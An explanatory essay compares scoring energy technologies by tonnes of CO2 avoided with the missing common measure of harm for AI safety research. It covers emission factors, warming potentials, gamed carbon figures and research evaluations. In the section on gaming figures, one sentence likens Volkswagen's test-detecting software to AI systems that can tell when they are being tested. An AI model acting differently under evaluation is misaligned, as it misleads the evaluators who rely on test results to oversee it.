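# Scoring technologies by their harm: carbon emissions in energy and the missing measure for AI research

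## Clean and dirty technology, safety and capabilities research

Many technologies affect people who neither make nor use them. Economists call these effects externalities, and they can be harmful or beneficial. The standard example of a harmful externality is the carbon dioxide from a coal-fired power station, which warms the climate for everyone, not only for the station's owner and customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has harmful externalities, from fraud and disinformation today to the catastrophes that some researchers expect from much more capable systems. Governments, companies and foundations pay for research to reduce the harm from energy and AI, and at some point they will want to know whether ten years of that research made the world safer.

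Analysts can measure a solar energy programme's effect on emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) describes how its office for efficiency and renewables pays independent evaluators to compare the effects of its research spending with what might have happened without the money. In one such evaluation, *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of DOE Investment in Photovoltaic Energy Systems*, O'Connor, Loomis and Braun (2010) drew two curves for the production cost of solar panels per watt, one from the actual record and one for an imagined industry that never had the department's help. They did the same for the panels' reliability. A sceptic can dispute the imagined curves, but the evaluators had a unit for their estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions that solar power avoided between 1976 and 2008.

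In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, chose 37 teams from almost 300 applicants to study how to keep AI beneficial. According to Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015), the teams would receive about $7 million over three years from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 of this and reviewed the results after the projects had run for a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, along with staff impressions of which projects seemed promising, but does not estimate how much less dangerous AI had become. The foundation called the results "somewhat difficult to assess", partly because the grant's main purpose was to help a young field grow.

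Eighteen months is early to judge research. A new review could track the citations and careers that came out of those 37 projects, but it would still have to measure the results in something other than risk.

### Counterfactuals, proxies and the date of the score

Both reviews depend on what would have happened without the technology or research in question. Open Philanthropy's staff could not determine even which projects would have received money without the foundation's contribution. About eight of the 37 were below the funding cutoff when the foundation decided to contribute, but the institute might have funded some of them anyway by reducing its other grants.

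The papers and workshops are proxies: things that one can measure, used in place of the quantity one wants to know. A proxy is useful only as far as it moves with that quantity, and Open Philanthropy gave a reason to doubt that these do. Its staff had become more worried about proposals that mention AI safety but in practice continue work that the researchers would have done anyway. A project of that kind adds to the count of papers and leaves the danger where it was. (Tonnes of carbon dioxide are a proxy as well, for climate damage, though one with properties that suit it to the purpose.)

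Analysts can score a technology after the fact, by effects that have already occurred, or before the fact, by forecasts. The solar evaluation of 2010 was done after the fact. *The environmental and public health benefits of achieving high penetrations* uses forecasts, and models two scenarios for the United States from 2015 to 2050. In one, solar power becomes cheap enough to supply 14% of the country's electricity by 2030 and 27% by 2050. In the other, nobody adds any solar after 2014. The benefit is the difference between the two scenarios.

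In either case the calculation has the same form:

avoided emissions = emissions without the technology − emissions with it

Once a technology is in use, analysts can measure or at least closely estimate emissions with it, but they have to imagine what emissions would have been without it. Beforehand, they must forecast both. The choice of baseline also determines what the estimate measures. If the baseline has no new solar after 2014, the estimate includes the emissions avoided by every later panel, regardless of who made the panels cheap. The evaluators of the department's research needed a narrower baseline, in which solar power exists but develops without that research.

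### Which way innovation goes

Clean and dirty technologies provide the same service, but clean ones emit less greenhouse gas. Wind farms and coal plants both supply electricity, so they compete for customers. They also compete for inventors, which economists study as directed technological change. *Directed technological change and general purpose technologies* (Andres, Dugoua and Dumas, 2022) starts from a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines. If a share *s* of scientists picks a sector, its average productivity *A* grows from one period to the next as *A*ₜ = (1 + γη*s*)*A*ₜ₋₁, where η is a scientist's chance of success and γ is the size of the improvement. When clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, the more productive sector has the larger market, so inventions there earn more and attract more scientists.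 Fossil fuels had a head start, which in the model tends to perpetuate itself until pollution taxes and subsidies for clean research offset it.

Economists count patents to see which technologies inventors worked on. Patent examiners give each application codes for its field of technology, and researchers sort the codes into clean, dirty and an intermediate class called grey. For electricity, Andres and colleagues count renewables, nuclear power and supporting technologies such as smart grids as clean, and burning coal, oil and gas as dirty. Grey covers efficiency improvements to dirty technology, along with biomass and waste. In transport, electric and hybrid cars are clean and the ordinary combustion engine is dirty. Andres and colleagues group applications that cover the same invention into families. For 1990 to 2018, they found 809,327 clean, 257,490 grey and 607,934 dirty families in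 electricity, and 795,408 clean, 298,645 grey and 206,598 dirty families in transport.

These counts measure effort. A patent on a battery that nobody builds counts as much as one on a battery used in millions of cars, and the classification includes no figures for tonnes emitted. The labels are credible because other people have already measured what coal plants and wind farms emit. They fit the grey class less well, because a more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per kilometre but also helps petrol cars compete with electric ones. AI has no natural place in the scheme. Andres and colleagues treat it as a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most parts of the economy, and point out that it can adjust the speed of a wind turbine or help a company explore for oil.

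### Safety and capabilities

If innovation has a direction, people can try to change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as a general policy toward dangerous inventions and called it differential technological development. Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom thought it probably impossible to block a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Many writers now call this "differential technology development", and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use low-emission energy as their model for it.

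Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a fossil fuel plant. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, limit the damage without changing the risky technology. Substitutes do the same job with less risk. Solar power is a substitute, and Sandberg finds it fairly obvious that its effect is roughly positive, but he is much less confident about technologies in general. In the 1960s, for example, Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar secret, and American engineers later translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

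Some disagreements, unlike the censors' mistake, would survive hindsight, because people differ about what the technology does to risk. Nielsen gives the example of a shield against long-range missiles. It looks defensive, yet many analysts argued that a country behind such a shield would be more tempted to strike first. His most telling example is AI. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, arguing that it would help against other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put work on superintelligence on that list. For technologies already in use, such as flame-retardant building materials, he thinks it is often reasonably clear whether they raise or lower risk. He finds this hard to tell for long-run bets on new technology, which are the decisions the idea was supposed to guide.

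In AI, the split is usually between safety research, which aims to make AI systems less dangerous, and capabilities research, which aims to make them able to do more. According to Sandberg, people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to build systems whose goals do not conflict with human flourishing, have a clear interest in safety methods advancing faster than capabilities. But one result can serve both aims. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can make harmful answers rarer and also make the model a better product. No examiner assigns codes to AI papers, and a paper on this method might need both a safety code and a capabilities code.

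Researchers also have no consensus on what counts as safety, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They defend a broad definition, on which a project belongs to the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as work on terrorism or on autonomous systems that escape control. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice the field often treats catastrophic risks from future systems as its real subject, or models itself on safety engineering. They argue that this narrower usage leads researchers to draw arbitrary lines between harms, when they should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

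How this dispute is resolved determines which harms a research score includes. A programme that made chatbots less biased but did nothing about catastrophe would score well with a funder who holds the broad view and badly with one who cares only about extreme risks. Agreeing on a definition would still not settle the score, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research by what a project aims to do. A project that sets out to reduce harm but increases it is still safety research under their definition, whereas the amount of carbon dioxide a technology emits does not depend on what its engineers intended.

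### Devices, technologies and research lines

People who compare energy with AI often compare different kinds of things. One can score a single device in use, such as a particular power station or car, or a technology across all its devices, such as solar power or the petrol engine. One can also score a research line, which is a body of related studies and methods judged as a whole, such as the work on refining silicon for solar panels or on training with human feedback.

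Energy analysts can measure emissions most reliably at the device, by metering the fuel a power station burns or the gas that leaves its chimney. Savings are a little harder to measure. In slides on the energy department's efficiency and renewables office, Moreno (2024) credited the office with helping to put more than 1.6 million alternative-fuel vehicles on the road and so cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 72 million tons. That figure, about 45 tons per vehicle, depends on an assumption about what the drivers would have driven otherwise.

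Scoring a whole technology depends more on assumptions. A solar panel emits no carbon dioxide while it runs, so the credit for its electricity comes entirely from other plants running less, and analysts must work out which ones. O'Connor and colleagues compared solar generation with the average mix of fossil fuels in each American state. To score research, they also had to estimate how much more slowly panels would have become cheap and reliable without the department's programmes, and then judge how much of the gain to attribute to the department. Neither can be measured directly, as emissions from a chimney can, and their report acknowledges interviews with current and retired executives and scientists from the companies that took part.

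AI has the same levels. A chatbot in service is a device in this sense, large language models are a technology, and training on human feedback is a research line. Arguments about whether AI research has made the world safer are nearly always about research lines, so comparing them with a metered power station unfairly makes energy look exact and AI hopeless. The power station's counterpart is the chatbot, some of whose harms people can observe and count. Research on human feedback should be compared with research on silicon, where the evaluators also had to imagine an industry that never existed. But they could express their estimate in kilowatt-hours of solar power and the emissions that each one avoided, whereas nobody has agreed on what quantity to use for human feedback.

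## What makes a tonne of CO2 a common unit of harm

A common unit is a single quantity that analysts can use to add up and compare the harm of different technologies. Tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) can serve as one for climate damage mainly because of chemistry and physics. People had to devise the rest of the unit, above all the rules for counting methane and other gases alongside CO2, and those rules include judgements that could have been different.

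### Calculating emissions from fuel

When a fuel burns, almost all of its carbon leaves as CO2. Operators want as much heat from their fuel as they can get, and complete combustion gives the most heat and the most CO2. Garg, Kazunari and Pulles (2006), in *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, put the share of carbon that burns at 99 to 100%. The guidelines come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and governments use them to count their national emissions. Because almost all the carbon burns, the amount of CO2 depends on the fuel and hardly at all on the boiler or engine. Burning also releases small quantities of two other greenhouse gases, methane and nitrous oxide, but these vary a good deal with the equipment and how people run it.

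To calculate CO2 emissions from fuel use, an analyst needs an emission factor, the mass of CO2 per unit of energy in the fuel. The IPCC's default factor for bituminous coal, a common power station fuel, is based on a carbon content of 25.8 kilograms per gigajoule. A carbon atom has a mass of 12, and a CO2 molecule, which also contains two oxygen atoms, has a mass of 44, so multiplying 25.8 by 44/12 gives 94.6 kilograms of CO2 per gigajoule. Natural gas has only 15.3 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, since much of its heat comes from burning hydrogen, and its factor is 56.1 kilograms of CO2 per gigajoule.

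A kilowatt-hour of electricity is 3.6 megajoules, but a power station must burn more than that to produce it, because it loses much of the heat. Hence:

grams of CO2 per kWh = emission factor × 3.6 ÷ efficiency

For a coal plant that turns 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity, this is 94.6 × 3.6 ÷ 0.38, or about 896 grams. For a gas plant with an efficiency of 55%, it is 56.1 × 3.6 ÷ 0.55, or about 367 grams. The coal plant emits 2.4 times as much. The fuels themselves account for a factor of 1.7, and the gas plant's higher efficiency accounts for the rest. (The IPCC's factors use net energy content, which leaves out the heat that goes into water vapour, so the efficiencies have to be on the same basis.)

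Coal and gas vary in composition, but not enough to change which emits more CO2. Garg and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 89.5 to 99.7 grams per megajoule for bituminous coal and 54.3 to 58.3 for natural gas. In the same two plants, these ranges correspond to 848 to 945 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal and 355 to 382 for gas.

Anyone with a fuel bill can do this calculation. A European Union regulation adopted the IPCC's coal factor and listed a standard energy content of 25.8 gigajoules per tonne of coal (Official Journal of the European Union, 2012). By those figures, a company that burns 1,000 tonnes of coal emits about 2,440 tonnes of CO2. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes an example from his own university in *The political economy of carbon trading*, a 2007 essay for the London Review of Books. The gas meters in the university's Edinburgh boiler houses still determined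 its gas bill, but the university also used the readings to calculate how many emission permits it needed under the European carbon market. American power stations in the sulphur dioxide market, by contrast, had to fit each smokestack with automatic measuring devices. Garg and colleagues consider continuous measurement of chimney gases generally too expensive to justify for CO2 alone.

Governments can also estimate total CO2 emissions from national fuel statistics. They take the fuel a country produced and imported, subtract what it exported, stored or turned into products such as lubricants, and assume the remaining carbon reached the air. They don't need to know who burned the fuel or how. Garg and colleagues recommend this calculation as an independent check on the sum of the individual sources, and suggest an uncertainty of plus or minus 5% for fossil fuel statistics where a country has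 no better estimate.

### From tonnes to degrees

CO2 stays in the air long enough for winds to spread it around the world, so a tonne from Texas has practically the same effect on global temperature as a tonne from Poland. The harm from a local pollutant such as sulphur dioxide varies with where it is emitted. Sulphur dioxide from a coal plant turns into acid rain, and the damage depends on which forests, lakes and people lie downwind. To compare two sources, an analyst would need to know their locations as well as how much they emit.

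Tonnes of CO2 from different sources can also be added together, because the gas from a car is chemically identical to the gas from a cement works. Removals can be subtracted, approximately. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) concludes that removing a tonne of CO2 from the air lowers the concentration by about as much as emitting a tonne raises it, though the effect of removal could be up to 10% smaller.

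Adding up tonnes of CO2 is useful because each tonne causes about the same amount of warming, however much has already been emitted. Allan and colleagues estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.45°C of global warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Warming stays almost proportional to total emissions because two effects roughly offset each other. As the concentration rises, each additional tonne in the air traps a little less heat, but the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air. This relationship is well established as long as people emit more CO2 than they remove, but much less so if they remove more than they emit.

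People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019. Multiplying by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives roughly 1.1°C, which matches the IPCC's best estimate of human-caused warming up to the 2010s. The match is partly luck, because the IPCC's figure also includes warming from methane and other gases and cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air.

The same multiplication works for a single power station. If the coal plant above generates 6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, it emits about 5.4 million tonnes of CO2 annually and, over 40 years, warms the world by about 0.0001°C. That is too small to detect, and the true number might be 40% higher or lower. But the uncertainty about how much harm a tonne does applies equally to the gas plant, so an analyst can still know which plant does more harm.

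This comparison also requires people to agree that more CO2 is worse, whereas there was no such agreement on whether Nielsen's missile shield would do good or harm. There is no known quantity beyond which further emissions cool the planet, and Allan and colleagues conclude that human-caused warming will stop only when CO2 emissions reach net zero, when people remove as much as they emit. More CO2 can be worse overall even though some cold regions may gain from milder winters, and even though the second degree of warming may well do more damage than the first.

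### The price of a tonne

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from one additional tonne of CO2. To estimate it, economists predict how the tonne changes temperature and how temperature changes harvests, health and coastlines over a century or more, then work out what those losses are worth in money today. The last step depends on the discount rate, the annual percentage by which economists mark down future costs. $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as less than $8 today at a rate of 5%, and as $138 at 2%.

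The estimates therefore vary widely. In 2021 a working group of U.S. federal agencies valued the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $14 with a discount rate of 5%, $51 with 3% and $76 with 2.5%. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency, using newer models and a rate of 2%, put its central estimate at $190. MacKenzie's 2007 essay already described a fierce dispute over the low discount rate in the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change.

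None of this affects the ranking of the two power stations, because the price multiplies both by the same number:

| Social cost of a tonne | Coal, damage per kWh | Gas, damage per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | 1.3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| $51 | 4.6 cents | 1.9 cents |
| $190 | 17.0 cents | 7.0 cents |

The price per tonne does affect which plant is worth choosing. If electricity from the gas plant cost 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the climate benefit of choosing it would be worth less than the extra cost at $14 or $51 a tonne, but more at $190. So a ranking by tonnes can show which technology does less climate damage, but not how much more to pay for it.

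Governments can still act on the tonnes alone. When the U.S. Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in 1990, it chose, according to MacKenzie, a cut of ten million tons a year from the 1980 level, a memorable round number roughly consistent with the science of acid rain. Congress did not try to calculate the best level of pollution. MacKenzie thinks this was fortunate in a way, because cost-benefit studies of contentious issues tend to get stuck on quantities that people can only estimate.

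### Converting other gases

So far the unit has covered only CO2. Other gases warm the climate as well, and they differ in strength and in how long they last. Methane is much stronger, but has an atmospheric lifetime of only about twelve years. To put such gases on one scale, policymakers use CO2-equivalent, the amount of CO2 judged to have the same climate effect as a given amount of another gas over a chosen period. The usual conversion factor is the global warming potential (GWP):

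GWP of methane = heat trapped by 1 kg of methane over the period ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of CO2 over the same period

In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, a tonne of methane from fossil fuels counts as about 83 tonnes of CO2 over 20 years, about 30 over 100 years and about 10 over 500 years. The figure falls over longer periods because CO2 goes on trapping heat after the methane has almost all gone. Methane has a lifetime of twelve years, so it exerts about four-fifths of its effect within the first 20 years and practically all of it within a century.

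Slides from an IPCC workshop on these metrics give an example with 1,000 tonnes of carbon, of which 980 end up as CO2 and 20 escape as methane. That makes 3,593 tonnes of CO2 and 26.7 tonnes of methane. At methane's 100-year value, 29.8 before rounding, the total is 4,388 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. At the 20-year value, it would be about 5,800. Leaking 2% of the carbon as methane therefore adds 22% to the emissions at the 100-year value and 62% at the 20-year value.

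The choice of time period can reverse a ranking, which the price of a tonne cannot do. Suppose one plant emits 100 tonnes of CO2 and another emits 50 tonnes of CO2 and one tonne of methane. The second plant does less harm over 100 years, with 80 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but more over 20 years, with 133. Physics cannot determine which period is right. Someone who fears rapid warming in the next few decades has a reason to use 20 years. Someone who cares about the climate people will inherit in 2150 has a reason to use a long period, because today's methane will be gone by then but much of the CO2 will remain. The period therefore also matters when judging gas as a replacement for coal.

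Policymakers nearly always use a time horizon of 100 years, for reasons that have little to do with science. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave values for 20, 100 and 500 years. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, chose 100 years. One of the scientists who developed the metric later wrote that he and his colleagues had not meant it as a universal standard for policy.

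MacKenzie (2009), in *Making things the same*, studies how people made carbon markets possible, including how they converted between gases. Once a regulator accepts a rate of exchange, a company can offset CO2 from a boiler in Scotland by preventing the release of another gas in China. He also examines accountants' struggle to find a standard treatment for emission rights in company books. He suggests a "politics of market design", in which people fight over the technical rules to make carbon markets cut emissions more effectively, instead of simply accepting or rejecting the markets.

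Economists were imagining such exchange rates decades before Kyoto. In *Material Markets*, MacKenzie traces tradable pollution permits to J. H. Dales, a University of Toronto economist who was thinking in 1968 about waste in the Great Lakes. Dales assumed that someone could work out how to convert different waste products into "equivalent tons", and went on to the economics. For greenhouse gases, establishing that equivalence took years of laboratory work and negotiation.

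The rates for converting other gases to CO2 still change. HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, counted as 11,700 times as potent as CO2 under the Kyoto rules, but the IPCC's 2007 report put it at 14,800, as Washington Monthly noted. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would therefore count as preventing 26% more CO2-equivalent under the newer value. Some of the measurements behind the conversions were also uncertain. In a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, the University of Reading recounts that published values for how strongly some of the most abundant gases of this family trap heat differed by more than 20% before its researchers and a team in Oslo compared them in detail. Methane has several values even over a fixed period of 100 years. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* finds three, under six labels, in the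 IPCC's latest assessment, and the choice among them depends partly on whether the methane came from fossil fuels and whether an analyst counts its carbon elsewhere.

Lynch, Cain and colleagues object to any single conversion factor for a short-lived gas. A cattle herd of constant size keeps releasing methane, but older methane breaks down at about the same rate, so the herd adds little further warming. A power station with constant CO2 emissions adds to the warming every year. Under a 100-year GWP, the two can have the same CO2-equivalent emissions. Lynch and colleagues describe an alternative, GWP*, that bases the CO2-equivalent of methane mainly on changes in the rate of emission. This tracks temperature better, but it doesn't always measure what a regulator needs to know. Under GWP*, a large, steady herd would score low even though the world would be cooler without it, and a new small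 herd could score higher.

Accountants have also had to decide where to count CO2. Burning wood emits about 112 grams of CO2 per megajoule under the IPCC's defaults, more than burning coal. Yet countries leave CO2 from burning wood and other biomass out of their energy totals and count any lasting loss of carbon under land use. This avoids counting the same carbon twice, and it makes sense if the forest accounts are accurate. But a power company that looks only at its own energy emissions will count wood as a fuel with no CO2 emissions.

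### Harms outside the unit

Even a perfect count of CO2-equivalent would cover only the harm that greenhouse gases do to the climate. A hydroelectric dam can flood a valley or collapse, and a nuclear plant can have an accident that forces people from their homes. Emissions per kilowatt-hour don't measure these harms. A wind farm and a solar farm might also have nearly equal emissions but take up very different amounts of land.

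Cutting CO2 sometimes cuts air pollution too, as when less coal is burned. But Allan and colleagues expect that, even in scenarios with steep cuts in greenhouse gases, many polluted regions will not meet the World Health Organization's air quality guidelines in the near term. Measures aimed directly at air pollutants clean the air faster, but they can conflict with the climate score. For example, filtering sulphur from a chimney can save lives but slightly warm the planet, because the aerosols that harm people who breathe them also reflect sunlight and mask some of the warming. Allan and colleagues estimate that aerosols and other human influences apart from the long-lived greenhouse gases had cooled the world by up to 0.8°C by the 2010s.

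Pricing each of these harms and adding them up in money would bring back the disputes that tonnes avoid. Dalsgaard's *The commensurability of carbon* (2013) finds that the most controversial possibility in carbon trading is that carbon could become a universal measure of value, applied to parts of life that some people regard as separate. A tonne of CO2 is easier to defend as a unit when people use it only to measure harm to the climate.

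### Gaming the figures

Once money depends on a number, people have a reason to manipulate it. They have less room to do so when more of the number comes from a meter. In the early European carbon market, a company could choose between the standard emission factor for its type of fuel and one specific to the fuel it burned. If its coal contained more carbon than average, it could keep the standard factor and understate its emissions. MacKenzie estimated the possible gain at around 2%, which is small for one plant but could affect the supply of permits across the market.

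The errors for cars were much larger. A car's official CO2 rating comes from a laboratory test on rollers, and manufacturers could prepare cars for it in ways that few drivers would copy, such as fully charging the battery and turning off the air conditioning. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared European ratings with fuel records from about a million cars. In 2016 it reported that real emissions had exceeded the official figures by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and by about 42% for those sold in 2015. Volkswagen went further by installing software in its diesel cars that detected the test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during it. AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them create a similar difficulty. The understated CO2 ratings gave manufacturers undeserved credit for efficient cars, but national totals still included the CO2 because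 governments calculate them from fuel sales.

Carbon offsets have no such check. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in industrialised countries could pay for projects in developing countries and receive a credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent that the projects prevented. The number of credits depended on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can measure. This uncertainty was unusually lucrative for factories that destroyed the greenhouse gas HFC-23, because each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits.

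The campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010) examined a World Bank fund that had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two Chinese factories for about $980 million. That is roughly $7.50 per credit, or $88,000 for each tonne of HFC-23. An article in The Ecologist (2010) put the cost of destroying the gas in all developing countries at $60 million a year for some 300 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or 20 cents per credit. At those prices, a factory could profit from making more of the waste gas in order to destroy it. EIA alleged that both factories had done this, producing as much HFC-23 as the rules would reward. Its accusations do not establish how many of the 130 million credits were false. But European companies could exchange such credits for permits, so each false credit allowed them to emit a real tonne of CO2.

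## Scoring an energy technology after the fact

To score a wind farm or a gas plant, an analyst first chooses the service to compare, usually a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and decides which activities to count. The analyst then adds up the greenhouse gases from those activities and subtracts the total from what other plants would have emitted to provide the same service. Dividing the extra cost by the difference gives the cost per tonne avoided. Most of this is measurement and arithmetic, but the analyst has to estimate what the other plants would have emitted.

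### Emissions over the life cycle

A coal plant emits most of its CO2 from its own chimney, though someone also has to mine the coal and build the plant. A wind turbine has no chimney, and its emissions come from making steel, pouring concrete and sending out maintenance crews. Life-cycle assessment counts all of these, from the extraction of raw materials to the scrapping of old equipment, and divides the total by the electricity produced. UNECE (2022), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, did this for plants in twelve world regions, using 100-year global warming potentials to convert methane:

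| Technology | Grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 751–1,095 |
| Natural gas | 403–513 |
| Solar panels | 8–83 |
| Offshore wind | 12–23 |
| Onshore wind | 7.8–16 |
| Nuclear | 5.1–6.4 |

These ranges show how results vary between regions and designs, and UNECE did not estimate the uncertainty of each figure. The nuclear range is narrow partly because the analysts used one set of worldwide data for the fuel. Still, the highest figure for solar panels is about a fifth of the lowest for gas, so the choice of region cannot reverse their ranking. The differences between wind, nuclear and the best solar panels are only a few grams and depend much more on the assumptions.

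For wind and solar, the main assumption is how much electricity the equipment will produce before it wears out. Suppose that building, maintaining and scrapping a 2.5-megawatt turbine emits 1,200 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. UNECE assumes that an onshore turbine lasts 20 years and produces on average 22.8% of its maximum output in the European Union and 33.4% in the United States. The European turbine would generate about 100 million kilowatt-hours and score 12 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the American one would generate 146 million and score 8 grams. If the European turbine ran for 30 years, it would also score 8 grams.

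The boundary, the set of activities the analyst counts, matters more for carbon capture. UNECE models a coal plant with equipment that captures 90% of the CO2 in its exhaust. Running the equipment lowers the plant's efficiency from 36.8% to 26.2%, so the plant burns 40% more coal per kilowatt-hour. By the fuel calculation in the previous section, chimney emissions fall 86%, from about 925 grams per kilowatt-hour to 130. Over the whole life cycle, which includes the extra mining, UNECE's figure for Europe falls 64%, from 1,020 grams to 367.

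UNECE compares technologies per kilowatt-hour delivered to the grid, leaving out storage and additional grid connections. A kilowatt-hour is not quite the same service from every plant, because a wind farm, unlike a coal plant, cannot run on a windless evening. An analyst who wants to compare reliable supply has to add the impact of batteries or backup plants to the wind farm's score. UNECE warns that this extra impact may not be negligible.

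Even estimates for existing plants can contain old forecasts. The IPCC's fifth assessment report gave a median of 820 grams for coal power. When Oberschelp, Pfister and colleagues later modelled nearly every coal-fired unit in the world, they found an average of 1,130 grams, 38% more. UNECE suspects that part of the gap comes from a widely cited German study, which assumed efficiencies of 46 to 50% for plants in 2020. Reviewers may have passed these figures on until they reached the IPCC. Real plants were less efficient, and anyone with their fuel and output records could find the error.

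### Average and marginal emissions

The analyst now has to decide what the new plant replaced. One option is to use the grid's average emissions, which are its total emissions divided by its total output. The International Energy Agency publishes such figures and documents how it calculates them from the CO2 intensities of the different fuels. The other option is to use marginal emissions, those of the plants that produce less because the new one is running. Grid operators usually turn down the plants with the highest running costs, and these may be much cleaner or much dirtier than the average.

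At the earlier figures of 896 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal and 367 for gas, a grid that gets 80% of its electricity from nuclear power and 20% from coal averages about 179 grams. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so when a new wind farm starts up, the operator turns down coal, and each kilowatt-hour of wind avoids 896 grams. A grid that gets 70% from coal and 30% from gas averages 737 grams. If gas costs more than coal there, the operator turns down gas, and each kilowatt-hour of wind avoids only 367 grams. The wind farm therefore avoids about four times as much carbon on the coal-heavy grid if we use average emissions, but more than twice as much on the nuclear-heavy grid if we use marginal emissions.

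Marginal emissions better measure the effect of adding a wind farm, though an average is enough for dividing a grid's existing emissions among its customers. But the marginal plant changes from hour to hour. On a very windy night, the operator may have to turn down other wind farms, and the new one then avoids almost no emissions. Over 20 years, the wind farm can also affect which plants companies build and close. If it allows the coal-heavy grid to close a coal plant early, it avoids more emissions than the hourly figures include. The solar evaluators of 2010 used an intermediate method. They averaged emissions across fossil-fuel plants, leaving out nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which would mostly have run anyway, but they did not identify the marginal plant.

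### Cost per tonne avoided

Once the analyst has chosen a comparison, the cost is simple to calculate:

cost per tonne avoided = extra cost per kWh ÷ tonnes avoided per kWh

Suppose that wind power emits 12 grams per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle and costs 2 cents more than the electricity it replaces. On the two grids above, the cost of avoiding a tonne would be:

| | Using average emissions | Using marginal emissions |
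|---|---|---|
| Mostly nuclear grid | $120 | $23 |
| Mostly coal grid | $28 | $56 |

A government willing to pay $50 a tonne would build its wind farm on a different grid depending on which method it used, even though nobody disputes the turbine's emissions or price.

Cost per tonne of CO2 avoided is misleading when the clean option saves money. If two kinds of insulation each save $100, but one avoids one tonne of CO2 and the other avoids two, their costs per tonne are −$100 and −$50. The first appears better because its cost per tonne is lower, even though it avoids less CO2 for the same savings. In such cases it is safer to report the money and the tonnes separately.

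Cost per tonne also tends to undervalue new technologies. An expensive early solar panel avoids few tonnes for its price, and the ratio leaves out how it helps engineers make the next one cheaper. Funders usually support research for that later effect.

### Was the research worth it?

In the fiscal year 2000 budget legislation, a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives ordered an evaluation of the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978. The National Research Council, which advises the U.S. government on science, appointed a committee to examine the research's actual outcomes. The committee's study, *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), covered programmes that had cost $22.3 billion.

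The committee prepared 39 case studies. Twenty-two covered fossil energy, where the projects were large, and accounted for 73% of the spending. The other 17 covered energy efficiency, where the department had paid for many small projects, and accounted for only about 20%. The committee chose these 17 by judgement, not random sampling, to represent the programme's successes and failures.

For each case, the committee filled in a table with rows for economic, environmental and security benefits. The columns separated benefits by how certain they were:

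| Column | When it applied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realized benefits | The technology was ready and conditions favoured its sale | Window glass with a coating that reduces heat loss |
| Options benefits | The technology was ready, but prices or policies would have to change | Power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it |
| Knowledge benefits | Any other case in which people learned something, including failed projects | An abandoned Stirling engine for cars |

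The committee estimated that the efficiency programmes it reviewed had produced about $30 billion in economic benefits, while the department had spent roughly $7 billion on all its efficiency research. Most of the $30 billion came from three fairly modest projects for buildings. Fossil energy research produced nearly $11 billion in benefits. Programmes from 1986 to 2000 cost $4.5 billion and returned $7.4 billion, while those from 1978 to 1986 cost $6.0 billion and returned $3.4 billion. Much of the early money went to large plants for making liquid fuel and gas from coal, which the government built in a hurry after the oil crises.

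The committee valued the environmental benefits of both programmes at $60 billion to $90 billion. A large part came from a single fossil energy programme that reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm air quality. A score in tonnes of CO2 would have mostly missed the greatest environmental success in the study. The committee measured environmental benefits in dollars but kept them in a separate row from economic benefits. According to National Research Council notes on the method, it could in principle have added up the three kinds of benefit in dollars, but thought that separate rows would better show what the research had achieved.

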